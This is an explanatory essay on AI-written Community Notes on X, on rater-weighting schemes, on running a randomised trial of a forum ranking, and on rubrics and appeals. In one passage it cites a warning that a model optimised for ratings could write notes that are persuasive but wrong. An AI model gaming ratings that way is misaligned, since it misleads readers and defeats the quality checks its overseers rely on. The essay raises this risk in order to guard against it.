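The largest AI writer belongs to X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that raters found helpful. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, partly because another model can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if they suggest it will fail. People decide which notes appear, but models increasingly influence which notes people rate.

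X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit, based on the writer's "hit rate". This is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of its notes with enough ratings to count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A forum could use a similar quota for AI comments, so that a model can post more only if readers rate its earlier comments as helpful.

All three evaluations mainly use raters' verdicts to measure the quality of notes. Li and colleagues warn that a model optimized for high ratings could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. To rule this out, specialists would have to check a random sample of the notes that X showed.

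### Bridging compared with expertise weighting

Bridging favors content that people on both sides approve of, while expertise weighting gives more influence to people who know the subject. Which method is better depends on why voters get things wrong.

Bridging should help when voters err out of loyalty to a side. Expertise weighting might not, since experts can be partisan too. If the errors arise because the subject is technical, bridging does little. On a forum divided mainly over AI policy, for example, neither camp may understand the statistics of a school-meals trial, and a misconception they share would easily pass a bridging test.

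The two can also work together. Goyal and colleagues point out that the present formula adjusts for viewpoint but then gives every rater equal influence over a note's helpfulness, i_n. They multiply i_n by a number for each rater, ρ, that measures how closely that person's ratings follow the quality of notes. In a test on 45 million ratings from 2024, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the present method's accuracy on notes with many ratings.

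If notes needed fewer ratings, they would appear sooner. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which a note cut reposts by about half if it appeared within 12 hours, but by less than 10% if it appeared after about 48 hours.

But the program learns ρ from the ratings themselves, so it shares the Dawid-Skene method's weakness of underrating someone who alone is right.

Alimohammadi and colleagues instead give more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the formula accounts for their generosity and viewpoint, so a dissenter can keep full influence. Goyal and colleagues object that predictability isn't knowledge, since someone who marks every note helpful is perfectly predictable but provides no information about which notes are good. This objection seems right, and it is a reason for forums to test raters on questions with known answers where they can.

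Rewarding agreement may also change how people vote. Since September 2022, Community Notes contributors have had to agree with final verdicts often enough to earn the right to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the smaller viewpoint group then shrank from 41.6% to 36.2% of raters, and that its remaining members moved towards the centre. X also started showing notes to the general public that November, so the new rule may not be the only cause. Still, if a forum bases vote weights on agreement with the outcome, some voters will probably guess the outcome instead of saying what they think.

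For a forum, the most promising combination may be bridging among informed voters. A disputed technical claim would need approval from people in both camps who seem to understand the subject, but few posts would get enough such votes.

### A trial of a new ranking

A forum can't tell whether a new ranking is better by checking whether karma or clicks go up, because the ranking changes which posts people see and therefore which get votes. Li and Bakker's notes show how much unequal exposure can distort a comparison, even between texts about the same post.

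The forum should assign readers at random to the old or the new ranking for several months. Each group needs its own vote totals, or votes from one group would affect the other group's ranking. In both groups, one place in ten should go to a random recent post, so that the forum also collects ratings for posts that neither ranking would have shown.

To estimate the average quality of all posts from these ratings, the forum has to correct for unequal exposure. If one post had a 50% chance of reaching a reader and another had 5%, each rating of the second should count ten times as much as each rating of the first.

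The forum should collect ratings well after people open a post. A month later, for example, it could ask a random sample of them whether the post was worth their time, and whether they have since used it or changed their minds about it. Young proposed a similar test for karma. Specialists should also rate a sample of posts from both rankings, without seeing the author, the karma or the model's scores.

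The trial must be large enough to detect a useful difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points, each group needs about

16 × (standard deviation)² / d²

independent ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and the forum cares about a difference of 0.3, that is about 710 per group. But ratings of the same post resemble one another, just as pupils at the same school do. With 20 ratings per post and a correlation of 0.22 between them, the forum needs 1 + 19 × 0.22 = 5.2 times as many, or about 3,700 ratings of 185 posts in each group. A small forum would need to run the trial for longer or settle for detecting only large differences.

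Finding good posts that the new ranking buries requires a separate audit, because hardly anyone will read them and complain. If specialists read a random 100 of the 1,000 posts ranked near the bottom and find four that deserved readers, the ranking has probably buried about 40 good posts, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 99.

X's team could do something similar because people remained free to write notes on any post. The widest selection of posts available to AI writers included 73.4% of those on which people had written a helpful note. After a model filtered out posts it rated unpromising, the share fell to 55.8%. The team could tell only from the human-written notes that the filter had removed almost a quarter of the posts in the selection that deserved a note.

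The forum should keep the model, prompt and weights fixed during the trial, as X's team did for its June measurements. It should also decide in advance what to do if readers prefer one ranking and specialists prefer the other, because the trial can measure that disagreement but can't show whose opinion should count.

A trial of a few months will also miss slower effects, such as writers learning to tailor their writing to the judge model, so the forum should keep the random places and the audits after the trial ends.

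### Choosing the rubric and handling appeals

Someone has to decide whether truth counts twice as much as novelty and whether a clear explanation of an old idea belongs on the front page. Accuracy tests can't settle these questions because the answers depend on the forum's purpose.

Moderators could write the rubric and members could vote on it. If that vote used karma weights, the people the old ranking favoured would have the most power over the new one, so equal votes seem fairer here. The forum could also test a draft by asking members from different camps to score the same 30 posts with it. If they understand a criterion differently, a model's scores on it will mean different things to different readers.

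The forum could store the three scores separately and let each member choose how much each one counts. Most members would probably keep the default weights, so the choice of default would still matter.

Publishing the rubric helps authors understand their scores, but it also helps them tailor their writing to the judge, which is why X withholds its prompts. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the criteria, the weights and some scored examples, but keep the exact prompt private and let a few elected members inspect it.

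Authors can appeal only if they know that a score held their post back. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that lets some users download the labels that limit their posts' reach, Social Media Today reported. But onyxdigital found that X's code exempts government accounts and some other high-ranking accounts from the label for bad replies, while still setting the ranking scores of those replies to zero. If the tool shows only labels, these users won't learn that their replies were demoted.

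onyxdigital also reads the European Union's Digital Services Act as requiring platforms to give users reasons when they restrict a post's visibility, including by demoting it, but not to publish their prompts. It is less clear that an ordinary low score counts as a restriction.

Whatever the law requires, a forum should show authors each score, the reason for it and the passage or source behind any verdict on a claim. The author of the school-meals post could then object that the checker had relied on a news story instead of the trial report. A person should decide the appeal, since another run of the same model may repeat the mistake. Li and colleagues suggest helping people rate notes by having one model attack a note and another defend it. The same method could quickly give a moderator both sides of an appeal.

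If an appeal succeeds, the forum should correct the score and show the post again as if it were new, because a post hidden for its first week loses most of its readers. Successful appeals would also reveal recurring errors. But confident authors may appeal more often than others with equally good cases, so moderators should also review a random sample of low scores that nobody challenged.
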